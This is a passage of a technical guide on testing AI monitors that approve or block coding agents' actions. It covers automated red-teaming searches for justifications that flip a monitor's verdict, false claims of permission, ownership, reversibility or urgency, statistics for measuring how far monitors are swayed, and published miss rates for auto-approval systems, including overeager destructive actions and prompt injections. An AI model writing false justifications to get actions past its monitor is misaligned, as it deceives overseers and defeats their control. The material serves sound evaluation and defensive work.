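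Finally, the text has to read like something the agent would write. In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) compared replies by three older models with human comments that had changed someone's mind in an online forum. In 83% of cases, crowd workers thought the model's reply was more likely to succeed. But nearly all the models' replies expressed trust in the reader, which the human comments seldom did, and they often opened with the phrase in the paper's title. A coding agent asking to run a command wouldn't normally start that way, and a monitor might react to the odd tone.

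Automatic measures of fluency won't catch this. In JUPE, the generic paragraph got the best fluency score of any text, yet human raters found it the least readable. A better test is whether programmers can tell the justifications from explanations in the agent's real logs, as with invented scenes. The human-written texts need this test too, because people tend to use abbreviations and office shorthand that an agent wouldn't.

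## Searching automatically for varied justifications

If a writer model produces only one justification per action, the monitor has fewer chances to make a mistake than in real use, where an agent may rephrase a refused request and thousands of agents may ask for similar actions. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) calculates that if each justification has a 1% chance of winning approval for a harmful action, at least one of 90 independent attempts would succeed about 60% of the time.

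That figure depends on the attempts being independent, but ninety versions of the same argument will mostly succeed or fail together. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that near-duplicates and varied attempts give different success curves, and recommends fixing the number of attempts in advance and controlling for how much they repeat each other. A tester therefore needs many justifications per action that differ in substance.

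### Why models repeat themselves

Language models can easily produce ninety justifications, but many of them will make the same point. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) studied more than 70 models on open-ended requests and found heavy repetition within each model and between models, even with settings that make output more random. Using more models to write justifications may therefore add less variety than a tester would hope.

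Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute some of this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They asked each of 15 models 50 times for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 replies compared time to a river. But the replies also contained 36 other comparisons, including a pickpocket and a glacier, and prompting for variety reliably raised the measured variety.

To summarize such a distribution, they use the effective number of ideas,

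exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of idea i. Ten equally common ideas give 10, and one idea that crowds out the rest gives a number close to 1. Among the 617 replies that committed to a single metaphor, 11 different comparisons appeared, but the effective number was only 1.86.

Reading a handful of outputs won't reveal how much a model repeats itself. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) notes that samples can look unique to individual users even when the model repeats itself across many outputs. What a model repeats depends on its family, its size and the prompt, so using a different model to write the justifications, or changing its instructions, should add some variety.

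### Four ways to search

Automated red teaming uses one model to find another's failures. One model proposes a text, the target responds, and software scores the result and decides what to keep or try next. Most published work looks for jailbreaks, which get a model to break its own safety rules, or for prompt injections, but the same basic loop also works for justifications.

The simplest method is sampling and filtering. The tester supplies a list of actions, the writer drafts many texts for each, and a filter keeps the ones that change the monitor's verdict. The score is the share of drafts that do. Each draft requires one call to the writer and one to the monitor, and all the drafts can run at once. The usual problem is that few drafts change the verdict. The filter also keeps every failed draft that a grader wrongly counts as a success, so these errors accumulate when the pool is large.

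Iterative revision starts with one draft and rewrites it after each response. A run counts as a success if any version succeeds within a fixed number of attempts. In OpenAI's experiments, reported in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), an attacker that revised its text this way succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts. Revision is slower because each attempt has to wait for the previous one. Later drafts also tend to keep the first draft's idea.

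Quality-diversity search keeps an archive, a grid in which each cell holds the best example found of one type. The tester defines the types and supplies some starting examples. The software picks an example, alters it, tries it on the target and labels the result by type. If the new text scores higher than the one in its cell, it replaces it. Testers can measure the archive by its coverage, which is the share of cells filled, and its QD-score, which is the sum of the scores in all the cells. Every attempt needs labelling as well as scoring, which adds work, and a wrong label puts a text in the wrong cell.

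An archive doesn't guarantee variety either. *OpenRT* (2026) compared many attack methods and found that Rainbow Teaming, the best-known archive-based method, produced virtually identical prompts across different queries. This may be partly due to the implementation, since the same method filled 40–66% of the grid in another study described below.

Reinforcement learning trains the model that writes the justifications, making high-scoring texts more likely. The tester needs a model to train, a set of tasks and an automatic score. This is the most expensive method, and it typically fails through collapse, where the model finds something that works and repeats it.

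### Rewarding difference

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent collapse by having a model produce a varied list of goals, then using reinforcement learning to train an attacker to achieve them. In the full version, the attacker made five attempts in a row at each goal and received a higher reward for attempts that both worked and differed from its earlier ones.

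They tested the attackers on GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time. They measured variety with embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. Higher scores in the table mean more variety.

| Method (jailbreak experiment) | Variety | Variety of style | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Reward for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
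| Added reward for novelty ("curiosity") | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Varied goals, one attempt at a time | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Varied goals, reward for differing from earlier attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| The same, but comparing only style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

Rewarding varied justifications restored more than half of the variety that success-only training had lost, but lowered the success rate by ten points. The results varied a lot between training runs, especially for the curiosity method.

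The attackers also strayed from their assigned goals. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether each attack achieved its assigned goal, the success rate of the two multi-attempt versions fell to 3%. The attackers had mostly learned to satisfy a general detector of unsafe text. A writer model might similarly be told to make a false claim about ownership and write about permission instead. The tester should therefore measure variety in the finished texts, since varied instructions don't ensure it.

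*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) combined reinforcement learning with an archive, a grid of 14 categories of harm by 11 styles of attack, for 154 cells. Four attackers divide the styles between them, and each trains to produce attacks that succeed and belong in an assigned cell. The table gives the percentage of the grid that each method covered for three target models.

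| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting examples | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Iterative revision (PAIR) | 37 | 32 | 35 |
| Archive search (Rainbow Teaming) | 40 | 66 | 46 |
| Archive search with memory (Ruby Teaming) | 58 | 82 | 54 |
| Reinforcement learning for success (REINFORCE) | 58 | 58 | 68 |
| Training to sample in proportion to reward (GFlowNets) | 74 | 75 | 80 |
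| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 96 | 98 | 98 |

A cell counts toward coverage even if its best attack is weak, so the QD-score matters too. On Llama-3.1-8B, the QD-score was 102 for the new method, 80 for GFlowNets and 64 for REINFORCE. All three averaged about 0.7 per filled cell, so the improvement on this model came from filling more cells, not from stronger attacks.

The comparison favors the new method because, unlike REINFORCE and GFlowNets, it trained on the same grid that Wang and colleagues used for scoring. But the result doesn't depend on one model's labels, since the method still came first on all three targets when a different model relabelled the styles, and its QD-score on Llama fell only to 96. Training took about 48 hours, compared with 112 for REINFORCE and GFlowNets, because the four attackers could train in parallel.

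### What 2026 added

Rewarding an attacker only for success can narrow its search. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker three times with this kind of reward. After training, its attacks kept only 61–63% of the untrained attacker's spread, while success on the first attempt rose from 0–4% to 58–85%.

The loss of variety wasn't visible early on. In two of the runs, variety rose at first, in one case to 1.66 times its starting value. A check for near-copies would have missed most of the change, because even at the end only 13–21% of attacks were near-copies. The mix of strategies changed more, with one family accounting for none of the untrained attacker's 20 successes but 63% of successes late in training.

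Training an attack model may not inevitably collapse the variety of its attacks. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), the untrained model's successful attacks were only slightly more varied than those of the best trained models. Among the trained models, the more successful ones also had more varied successful attacks.

Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a single model often settled on a narrow class of attacks, whereas training against many models with different strengths encouraged it to look for each one's weaknesses. Training their attacker, GPT-Red, took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent production models.

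Researchers have also begun to report variety as a separate result. *AutoPI* (2026) does so for prompt injections, where most earlier work optimized for success and few queries without explicitly addressing variety.

Most testers probably don't need reinforcement learning, since plain justifications can work about as well as deliberate persuasion. A good first step is to sample widely across a planned grid. The tester can then iteratively revise the justifications in cells where the first drafts were poor. Training a dedicated writer model makes more sense for a company that already trains models and will reuse the writer many times.

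### Counting kinds of false claim

The harm categories and attack styles in these grids come from jailbreak research. For a monitor, the tester should measure variety mainly by the kind of false claim, such as a claim about permission, ownership, reversibility or urgency. The monitor has to check the user's messages or the ticket to catch a false claim of permission, and find out whether a backup exists to catch one about reversibility. A monitor may do the first check reliably but never do the second, and testing it only with reworded permission claims won't reveal that.

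Embeddings are a poor substitute for this count. Schaeffer and colleagues found that among pairs of replies that answered the same prompt with different ideas, 20–32% exceeded a similarity threshold that earlier work had treated as a sign of convergence. Embeddings can also overstate variety. Beutel and colleagues found that the curiosity method's attacks looked fairly uniform to a human reader despite seemingly high measured variety, and that an attacker could raise its variety score by adding arbitrary text. In Tava's data, shorter texts were further apart than longer ones even before training. Embedding distance is still useful for removing near-copies within a cell.

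A single action can't be used to test every kind of false claim. In the branch case, a claim that the deletion is reversible would be false, because some of the work exists nowhere else. But a claim that the user owns the branches would be true, because the fact sheet lists the user as the owner of all four. Testing a false ownership claim requires a different item, in which the branches belong to a colleague. Claims of urgency differ from the other three kinds because even a real deadline wouldn't authorize the deletion, so the monitor should block the action whether or not the claim is true.

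The counts in the table are invented to show what a search might produce. The first number in each cell is how many different justifications flipped the monitor's verdict from block to allow, out of the total that passed the quality checks (the second number).

| False claim about | Deleting data | Sending data out | Weakening security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | 9 of 40 | 6 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
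| Ownership | 5 of 40 | 2 of 38 | 0 of 6 |
| Reversibility | 3 of 40 | 0 of 0 | 1 of 40 |
| Urgency | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 3 |

The search tried at least 38 justifications in nine of the twelve cells and found a success in seven. A cell with no successes is stronger evidence when more justifications were tried. If the drafts are independent, no successes in 40 attempts rules out a true rate above about 7% with 95% confidence, while none in three attempts rules out only rates above 63%, so that cell is close to untested. The empty cell may not need filling, because few people would believe that the agent can take back data it has sent to a stranger.

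Of the 30 successes, 19 are about permission, 7 about ownership and 4 about reversibility, which gives an effective number of about 2.5 kinds. This ranking may not hold for other writers, items or monitors.

The labels should not come from the writer model, and each text should make only one false claim so that it belongs in one row. The table also needs a row for other claims, which people should read from time to time, because the table can only show gaps among the kinds of claim its designer thought of.

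### When the search selects the test items

Testing a monitor on the justifications that fooled it during a search exaggerates its weakness, partly because some of them succeeded by chance. Suppose a search tries 1,000 justifications on a monitor whose verdicts vary a little from run to run, and each has a 3% chance of winning approval. About 30 will succeed and enter the test set, but if the tester runs those 30 again, only about one will succeed.

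Selection can also be unfair in ways that a second run won't fix. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used each of 18 language models in turn to filter easy questions out of existing tests. The remaining questions were harder for nearly all models, but especially for the model that did the filtering, which usually fell several places in the ranking. The order of the other models also depended on which model did the filtering.

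On the two datasets that allowed a check, stronger filters also kept more questions that human annotators had disagreed about. A search for justifications could collect doubtful items in the same way, because a monitor may allow an action that raters wrongly labelled as harmful. New raters should therefore relabel a sample of the kept items, again before reading the justifications.

Selecting with one model can also miss another's weaknesses. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, took multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's examinations for judges and removed those that Claude Haiku 4.5 could guess from the options alone. With the question hidden, Haiku scored 20% on the remaining 8,128, below the 25% expected by chance, while GPT-5.6, which had played no part in the selection, scored 51.5%. This task is very different from approving tool calls, but a search that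 discards every justification that fails on one monitor could similarly discard ones that would sway another. Wallace and colleagues found that attacks developed against one of nine models didn't always work on the other eight.

Selecting with a group of models and a mild criterion does less damage. For one part of its test, *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept questions about Taiwan that at least one of seven models had answered wrongly. To check for bias, the researchers repeated the selection with six models and tested the one they had left out. The left-out models of middling ability scored within about three points of the other six, and the ranking stayed the same. But scores still fell, and a new model from outside the group got 72% on the full set and 59% on the selected one. Even careful selection can change the rates themselves while preserving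 a comparison between models.

A tester can use several development monitors to search for justifications, then report results on a monitor that had no part in the search. The development monitors should come from different families, which also encourages varied justifications. The final test should use new actions too, because the justifications may depend on details of the actions used in the search.

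The tester also needs an unselected sample, drawn at random from the first drafts in each cell. These drafts go through the usual quality checks, but the tester keeps them whether or not they sway a monitor. The flip rates might look like this, again with invented figures.

| Justifications | Development monitors | Monitor under test |
|---|---|---|
| Unselected sample | 6% | 5% |
| Kept by the search, in a fresh run | 45% | 14% |

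On the monitor under test, 5% is the rate for ordinary drafts from these writers, and the 14% rate shows that some of what the search found also works on a monitor it never tried. The 45% rate is high because the search chose those justifications for their effect on the development monitors, so it is little evidence of how other monitors would respond.

This design may underestimate the risk from an opponent who can try justifications on the monitor itself. To measure this risk, a tester can run a second search directly against the monitor under test, with a fixed number of attempts, and retest the successful justifications in fresh runs. The result belongs on a separate line of the report, along with the number of attempts, because *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) shows that a success rate based on the best of many attempts estimates something different from the success rate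 of a single attempt.

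## Measuring how far the monitor is swayed

Once the monitor has judged every version of every item, the tester needs to summarize the verdicts in a few numbers. One number isn't enough, because a rise in misses doesn't show whether the monitor has become more lenient in general or worse at recognizing harm.

A hypothetical test uses 800 distinct actions, 400 harmful and 400 harmless. The monitor judges each action twice, once with no justification and once with a claim that the user approved it. The claim is false for the harmful actions and true for the harmless ones.

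### Misses, false alarms and flips

Without justifications, the monitor allows 40 of the 400 harmful actions, so its miss rate is 10%. With justifications, it allows 100, or 25%. The change in the miss rate, 15 percentage points, is the simplest measure of how far the justifications swayed the monitor.

Because the monitor judged the same actions both times, the tester can also see which verdicts changed.

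| Harmful actions | Allowed with justification | Blocked with justification | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed without | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Blocked without | 70 | 290 | 360 |
| Total | 100 | 300 | 400 |

The flip rate uses only the second row. The monitor blocked 360 harmful actions when they came without a justification and allowed 70 of them when one was added, so the rate is 70/360, or 19.4%. The change in the miss rate also counts the ten actions that the monitor allowed without a justification but blocked with one, so it is (70 − 10)/400, or 15 percentage points.

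The flip rate is easy to understand, but it can mislead because it depends on how many answers the judge rejected to begin with. For this reason, Cai and colleagues chose not to use it for JUPE, their experiment on image questions. A judge that rejects 80 wrong answers and then accepts 40 of them has a flip rate of 50%. So does a judge that rejects four and then accepts two, although the first judge's reversals let through twenty times as many wrong answers.

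The flip rate also counts random variation as persuasion. Some monitors give different verdicts on the same input, so a monitor may block an action the first time and allow it the second. These random changes tend to cancel out in the change in the miss rate, because they go in both directions, but they can only raise the flip rate. Running the version without a justification twice shows how much they add. If the second run allows 8 of the 360 actions that the monitor blocked in the first, about 2 of the 19.4 points are noise. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) uses "flip rate" to mean this noise, the share of verdicts that change when the reviewer repeats the review.

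The 15-point rise is also uncertain, because another 400 actions would have given a somewhat different result. If f actions flip from block to allow, r flip from allow to block, and n is the number of actions, the standard error of the change is

√(f + r − (f − r)²/n) / n

With f = 70, r = 10 and n = 400, the standard error is √71/400, or 2.1 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 10.9 to 19.1 points. Treating the two runs as separate samples would give a wider interval, from 9.8 to 20.2 points. Pairing helps modestly here, but *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier work found paired analysis can be several times more powerful.

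The monitor blocks 20 of the 400 harmless actions without a justification and only 8 with one, so its false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 2%. The justifications therefore do some good as well as harm, and the tester needs a way to weigh the two changes together.

### Discriminability and the decision criterion

Signal-detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, provides two measures of a monitor's decisions. In this theory, the monitor gives each action a suspicion score and blocks every action that scores above a threshold. Harmful actions tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly. Discriminability, written d' ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two groups' average scores, in standard deviations. The decision criterion, c, describes where the threshold lies.

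The tester can't see the scores but can work both numbers out from the block rates. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.05) is −1.64. Then

d' = z(block rate on harmful actions) − z(block rate on harmless actions)

c = ½ [z(block rate on harmful actions) + z(block rate on harmless actions)]

A monitor that blocks both kinds of action equally often has a d' of 0, however strict it is. With c in this form, a lower value means the monitor allows actions more readily, and 0 means its miss rate equals its false-alarm rate.

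| Invented test | Without justification | With justification |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions blocked | 90% | 75% |
| Harmless actions blocked | 5% | 2% |
| d' | 2.93 | 2.73 |
| c | −0.18 | −0.69 |

Most of the fall in detection, from 90% to 75%, comes from the shift in the criterion. Suppose the operator could make the monitor stricter until it again blocked 5% of harmless actions. With d' at 2.73, z for the harmful actions would be 2.73 − 1.64, or about 1.08, which corresponds to a block rate of 86%. That would recover 11 of the 15 lost percentage points. The other four reflect the monitor's reduced ability to tell harmful actions from harmless ones.

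Even those four are doubtful. The fall in d' was only 0.20, and a rough calculation puts the 95% margin on that change at 0.3 to 0.4 either way, depending on how far the false alarms in the two runs overlap. The fall in c was 0.51, with a margin of at most 0.2. The invented test therefore shows that justifications made the monitor more lenient, but not that they made it less discerning. Changes in d' generally take more data to detect than changes in c, because they depend on the small number of false alarms.

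Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the detection rate is the usual way to expose a monitor that blocks everything, but it doesn't separate a loss of ability from a shift in the threshold. In the example, this difference falls from 85 points to 73 mostly because the threshold shifted, yet the drop looks like a serious loss of ability.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a real case of zero discriminability. It uses 102 dangerous tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task also has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. A guard model called TS-Guard blocked 8.8% of the dangerous commands and 8.8% of the safe ones, so its d' was 0 and no change of threshold would have helped. A different approver, which read a report of what each command had done in a trial run, blocked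 84.3% of the dangerous commands and 1.0% of the safe ones, for a d' of about 3.3.

### What the formulas assume

The figure of 86% assumes that the scores in each group follow a normal curve and that both groups have the same spread. Language models may not satisfy the second assumption. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) studied how well three small models' confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones, and found unequal spreads in every condition. The standard check is to plot z of one rate against z of the other as the threshold moves. Equal spreads give a line with a slope of 1, but the models' slopes were between 0.52 and 0.84. If the invented monitor had a slope in that range, resetting its threshold would restore detection to 81–85%. This correction is small, but it would grow if the threshold had to move further.

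A tester can avoid these assumptions by having the monitor rate each action's danger, for example from 1 to 10, and plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under this curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful action scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half.

Graded scores also make comparisons between two monitors fairer. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) points out that two judges at their default settings are two arbitrary points on two different curves. A judge that a company offers over the internet typically has no threshold to adjust, but the tester can ask it for a grade and set the threshold afterwards. However, a monitor asked for a grade may not behave exactly like the deployed one, which must output allow or block. The tester should therefore report the deployed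 monitor's actual verdicts first and use the curve as an additional diagnostic.

Rates of 0% and 100% cause another problem, because z is infinite there. The usual solution, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to the number of blocks and 1 to the number of actions. The corrected z depends on the number of actions tested. A monitor that blocks all of 400 harmful actions gets a z of 3.02, and one that blocks all of 40 gets 2.25, though neither made a mistake. When rates are this extreme, the raw counts are more informative than d'.

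The sign of c differs between papers. The textbook formula, used in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), has a minus sign in front, so if "yes" means blocking, a higher c means the monitor is more biased toward allowing actions. Comparing values of c between papers therefore requires checking which direction means stricter.

### What changed in the JUPE judges

Cai and colleagues used the formulas above, but measured how often judges rejected wrong and right answers instead of how often monitors blocked harmful and harmless actions. Plain justifications lowered the rejection of wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points and of right answers by 10.7, so the judges might seem to have become worse at telling the answers apart.

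On the z scale, the order is reversed, and the rate for right answers falls more. It falls by 0.42, from −0.73 to −1.15, while the rate for wrong answers falls by 0.34, from −0.19 to −0.53. The z scale gives more weight to a ten-point change when the rate is already low, since going from 23% to 13% nearly halves it. The two falls are similar in size, which is what happens when a judge remains as able to tell right answers from wrong ones but accepts answers more readily.

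Cai and colleagues calculated the changes for each judge and then averaged them. With plain justifications, c fell by 0.39 (95% interval 0.29 to 0.50) and d' rose by 0.04 (−0.16 to +0.26). This is good evidence that the judges became more lenient, but weaker evidence that discriminability stayed the same, since the interval for d' includes a loss of 0.16 from an average starting value of only about 0.6.

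The average also combines judges that behaved differently. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 3-27B both rejected 40.6% of wrong answers without an explanation, and 33.0% and 30.2% with a plain one. But Gemma's rejection of right answers fell from 33.3% to 17.9%, while Gemini's barely moved, from 6.1% to 7.1%. Testing only wrong answers would have missed this difference. Gemma's d' rose by 0.21, and Gemini's fell by 0.28. With fewer than a hundred answers of each kind, these single-judge figures are very uncertain (Gemini's change on right answers amounts to about one answer), so they are useful mainly for illustrating the method.

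Explanations can also make a judge stricter. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five models checked restaurant recommendations against a user's criteria. They were also given the assistant's account of how it had checked the recommendations, at one of four levels of detail, and could always see the review that exposed each error. The models caught at least 99% of the errors at every level, even when the assistant falsely claimed to have verified the criterion that the restaurant failed. But they also rejected more correct recommendations as the account grew longer. The false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96% for the most affected model, while two Claude models barely changed.

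The results may differ from JUPE's because the evidence was easy to read and always conclusive, or because the judge's instructions said that the assistant was sometimes wrong and that its claims should be verified. A test that counted only misses would have shown no effect from the explanations.

### Repeated tries

A miss rate describes one request, but an agent may ask again after a refusal. If each try has the same chance p of getting through, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

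1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p = 5% and the tries are independent, the monitor has a 40% chance of allowing a given action at least once in ten tries. But a 5% miss rate could also mean that the monitor always allows the same 5% of actions and always blocks the rest, in which case the rate stays at 5% after ten tries. An intermediate case is also possible, where the monitor might allow 10% of actions half the time and always block the others. The miss rate would then be 5% on a single try and just under 10% over ten.

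The tester can't distinguish these monitors by their single-try rates, so they have to measure repeated tries directly. They give each action k different justifications and record the share of actions for which at least one is approved. k should match the number of tries the product allows. Claude Code, for example, has a limit of three blocks in a row. If each try independently had a 5% chance of approval, three tries would have a 14% chance of at least one approval. If the real monitor sees its earlier refusals, the test has to include them too.

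### Ten justifications for one action

Testers often write several justifications for each action, since writing a new text takes less work than building a new situation. Suppose the invented test had used 40 harmful actions with ten justifications each. That would also make 400 comparisons, but they would contain much less information than comparisons on 400 different actions. If the monitor fails to recognize what a command does, it may allow that command with all ten texts, and the tester would learn little more from those ten comparisons than from one.

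The design effect measures how much information the repetition costs. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives it as

1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the number of results per group and ICC, the intraclass correlation, is 0 if results within a group are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. With ten justifications per action and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 400 comparisons are worth about 73 independent ones. The 95% interval for the rise in misses would then run from about 5 to 25 points, not from 10.9 to 19.1.

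Actions can also be related to each other. *Resolution Diagnostics* compared nine pairs of models with neighbouring ranks on a large knowledge test whose questions fall into 14 subjects. The median design effect was 1.88, but for one pair it was 31.5, because the difference between those two models came mainly from particular subjects. Similarly, a monitor might be easily swayed on actions that delete data but hardly at all on actions that send it out.

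The simplest way to allow for this is a bootstrap that resamples whole groups, which the software library *evalci* (2026) offers. The program draws 40 actions at random from the 40 in the test, allowing repeats, and includes all ten results each time it draws an action. It then calculates the rise in the miss rate and repeats the process a few thousand times. The range containing the middle 95% of these estimates is the interval.

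The usual corrections for grouping tend to give intervals that are too narrow when there are few groups. *GYROval* (2026) cites a common minimum of about 50 groups, so 40 actions would be slightly too few. Intervals that are too narrow seem common. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a study by Messing that found the standard errors from typical evaluations of language models are 40–60% too small, so correct intervals would be roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

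The tester can also work out in advance how many actions the test needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise of δ in the miss rate, the approximate number is

n = 7.85 (s − δ²) / δ²

where s is the share of actions whose verdict changes in either direction. If s is 20%, as in the invented test, detecting a 15-point rise takes about 62 independent actions, but a 5-point rise takes about 620. A small test that finds no significant effect may therefore have missed one that matters.

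### When nothing gets through

A monitor that blocks every harmful action in a test may still have a miss rate above zero. If it blocks all n independent harmful actions, the highest miss rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is about 3/n. For example, a monitor that blocks 300 out of 300 could still have a true miss rate of 1%.

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that none of 720 prompt-injection attacks (72 scenarios, each run ten times) had succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The upper limit on the success rate would be about 0.4% if all the runs were independent, but about 4% if the ten runs of a scenario always turned out the same way.

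In the same evaluation, 5.83% of attacks, or 42 of 720, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. That percentage would be the same whether one attack succeeded in each of 42 scenarios or all 42 successes came from five scenarios, including four where every attack worked. An attacker with ten tries per scenario would succeed in 58% of scenarios in the first case and only 7% in the second.

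These figures measure an agent and a monitor together. Without any monitor, fewer than one attack in a thousand succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the zero is very weak evidence of what auto mode added. GPT-5.6 Sol did depend on its safeguards, since 19.03% of attacks succeeded when it had full access. Anthropic commissioned the evaluation, and it notes that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review shortly before publication.

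### Published error rates of auto mode and Auto-review

Both companies have published error rates for their monitors, and Ji and colleagues tested auto mode independently on deliberately ambiguous tasks.

| Monitor and test | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked | Size of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, real overeager actions | 17% | | 52 |
| Auto mode, synthetic data leaks | 5.7% | | 1,000 |
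| Auto mode, ordinary use inside Anthropic | | 0.4% | 10,000 |
| Auto mode, ambiguous tasks (actions the monitor saw) | 70.3% | 31.9% | 160 |
| Auto-review, synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% | | Not published |
| Auto-review, synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% | | Not published |
| Auto-review, requests that users had approved | | 0.9% | Not published |

Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because it comes from real incidents. The monitor missed 9 of 52 actions, which gives a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. A later version that missed 10% or 25% of a similar set might therefore be no better or worse than this one. The monitor's fast first stage reportedly missed 6.6% of the same actions. That isn't a whole number of cases (three would be 5.8% and four 7.7%), so the figure may be an average over several runs.

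A d' calculated from the 17% miss rate and the 0.4% false-alarm rate would be misleadingly high, at 3.6, because the two rates come from different kinds of action. The harmful actions were difficult cases from real incidents, while the harmless ones were everyday tool calls, most of which probably looked nothing like an attack. A monitor can separate those two groups easily and still fail to tell a permitted deletion from a forbidden one. On the ambiguous tasks, where harmful and harmless actions looked more alike, auto mode blocked 29.7% of the harmful actions it saw and 31.9% of the harmless ones, which gives a d' of about −0.06, no better than guessing. Such tasks are hard to label, so some of the errors may be disputable, but the results still show how much d' depends on the choice of actions.

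The miss rate also depends on which actions are counted. Ji and colleagues report a rate of 81.0% for the whole system, which includes file edits inside the project. Auto mode allows these edits without consulting the monitor, and they made up 36.8% of the actions that changed something. The 81.0% is the right figure for someone deciding whether to rely on auto mode. The 70.3% is more relevant for testing justifications, because it covers only the actions the monitor reviewed, and a justification can't affect the monitor's decision on an action it never sees.

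Trębacz and colleagues don't give the number of cases behind the Auto-review results, so nobody can calculate a confidence interval. The 0.7% miss rate for prompt injections covers three kinds of attack: running outside code, stealing secrets and uploading data. The rate rose to 9.8% when they included destructive deletions and data tampering. They say that most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to block and that their researchers often agreed with the reviewer. They may be right, but that means a decision about labels changed the miss rate by a factor of fourteen.

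They also report catching 96.1% of the cases in MonitoringBench, counting a session as caught if the reviewer would have rejected at least one of its actions. Under this rule, a monitor can raise its score just by rejecting more actions. One that blocked a random 1% of actions would catch about 40% of sessions with 50 actions. The 96.1% should be reported with the false-alarm rate for whole harmless sessions.

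The 0.9% false-alarm rate is based on the assumption that every request a user approved was harmless. Users approve nearly everything, so some of the reviewer's refusals that were counted as false alarms may have been correct.

These results can't be used to rank the two monitors. Auto-review had the better figure on overeager actions, 9.7% against auto mode's 17%, but OpenAI used synthetic cases and Anthropic used real ones. The two products also send different actions to review. Wu and colleagues left Auto-review out of their comparison because Codex's default sandbox lets most of the actions in their tests run without review. A fair comparison would need the same actions, the same labels and matching sandbox settings.

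These figures also don't measure how far justifications sway either monitor, because neither company has published error rates for the same actions with and without a justification. Anthropic came closest when it found that its monitor performed worse on the overeager actions if it could read the agent's messages and tool results. But Anthropic gave no figures, and it added the messages and tool results together, so their effects can't be separated.

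### What a report must state

In the invented test, the monitor missed 100 of 400 harmful actions when it saw false claims of approval, compared with 40 without them, a rise of 15 percentage points (95% interval 10.9 to 19.1). When it saw true claims, it blocked 8 of 400 harmless actions, compared with 20 without them.

For readers to judge such a result, the report also has to include:

- the monitor's version, settings and policy, the date of the test, and confirmation that the justifications reached it
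- where the actions came from, who labelled them, and whether the labellers had read the justifications
- which models wrote the justifications, how often they declined, and whether a search had selected the texts for their success
- the number of different actions, of justifications per action and of repeated runs, and whether the intervals allow for the grouping
- counts of misses and false alarms for every version of the items, including the controls, with the table of changed verdicts for harmful and harmless actions separately
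- d' and c with their intervals, the direction in which c means stricter, and any correction for rates of 0% or 100%
- how many verdicts changed when the monitor saw the same input again
- the success rate over several tries, with the number of tries and whether the monitor could see its earlier refusals

The report should also say which comparisons the tester planned before seeing the results. A test with five kinds of justification and four monitors allows twenty comparisons against the version with no justification. Even if justifications had no effect, about one of the twenty would look significant at the usual 5% level. *evalci* corrects for this across every comparison, including those a tester might prefer to leave out.

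## What to change when the monitor is swayed

If justifications have only made a monitor more lenient, the easiest fix is to make it stricter again, but a stricter monitor can also block more ordinary actions. Anthropic found that the fast first stage of its monitor missed 6.6% of real overeager actions, compared with 17% for the full two-stage pipeline, but blocked 8.5% of ordinary tool calls, compared with 0.4%. At the first stage's rate, a session would reach its limit of twenty blocks after about 235 ordinary calls, and Claude Code would go back to asking the user.

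Making a monitor stricter can't help if it has become worse at telling harmful actions from harmless ones. It needs better evidence or has to make better use of the evidence it has. The remedies meant to do this differ a lot in the resources they require and in how well they have been tested.

### Hiding the agent's text

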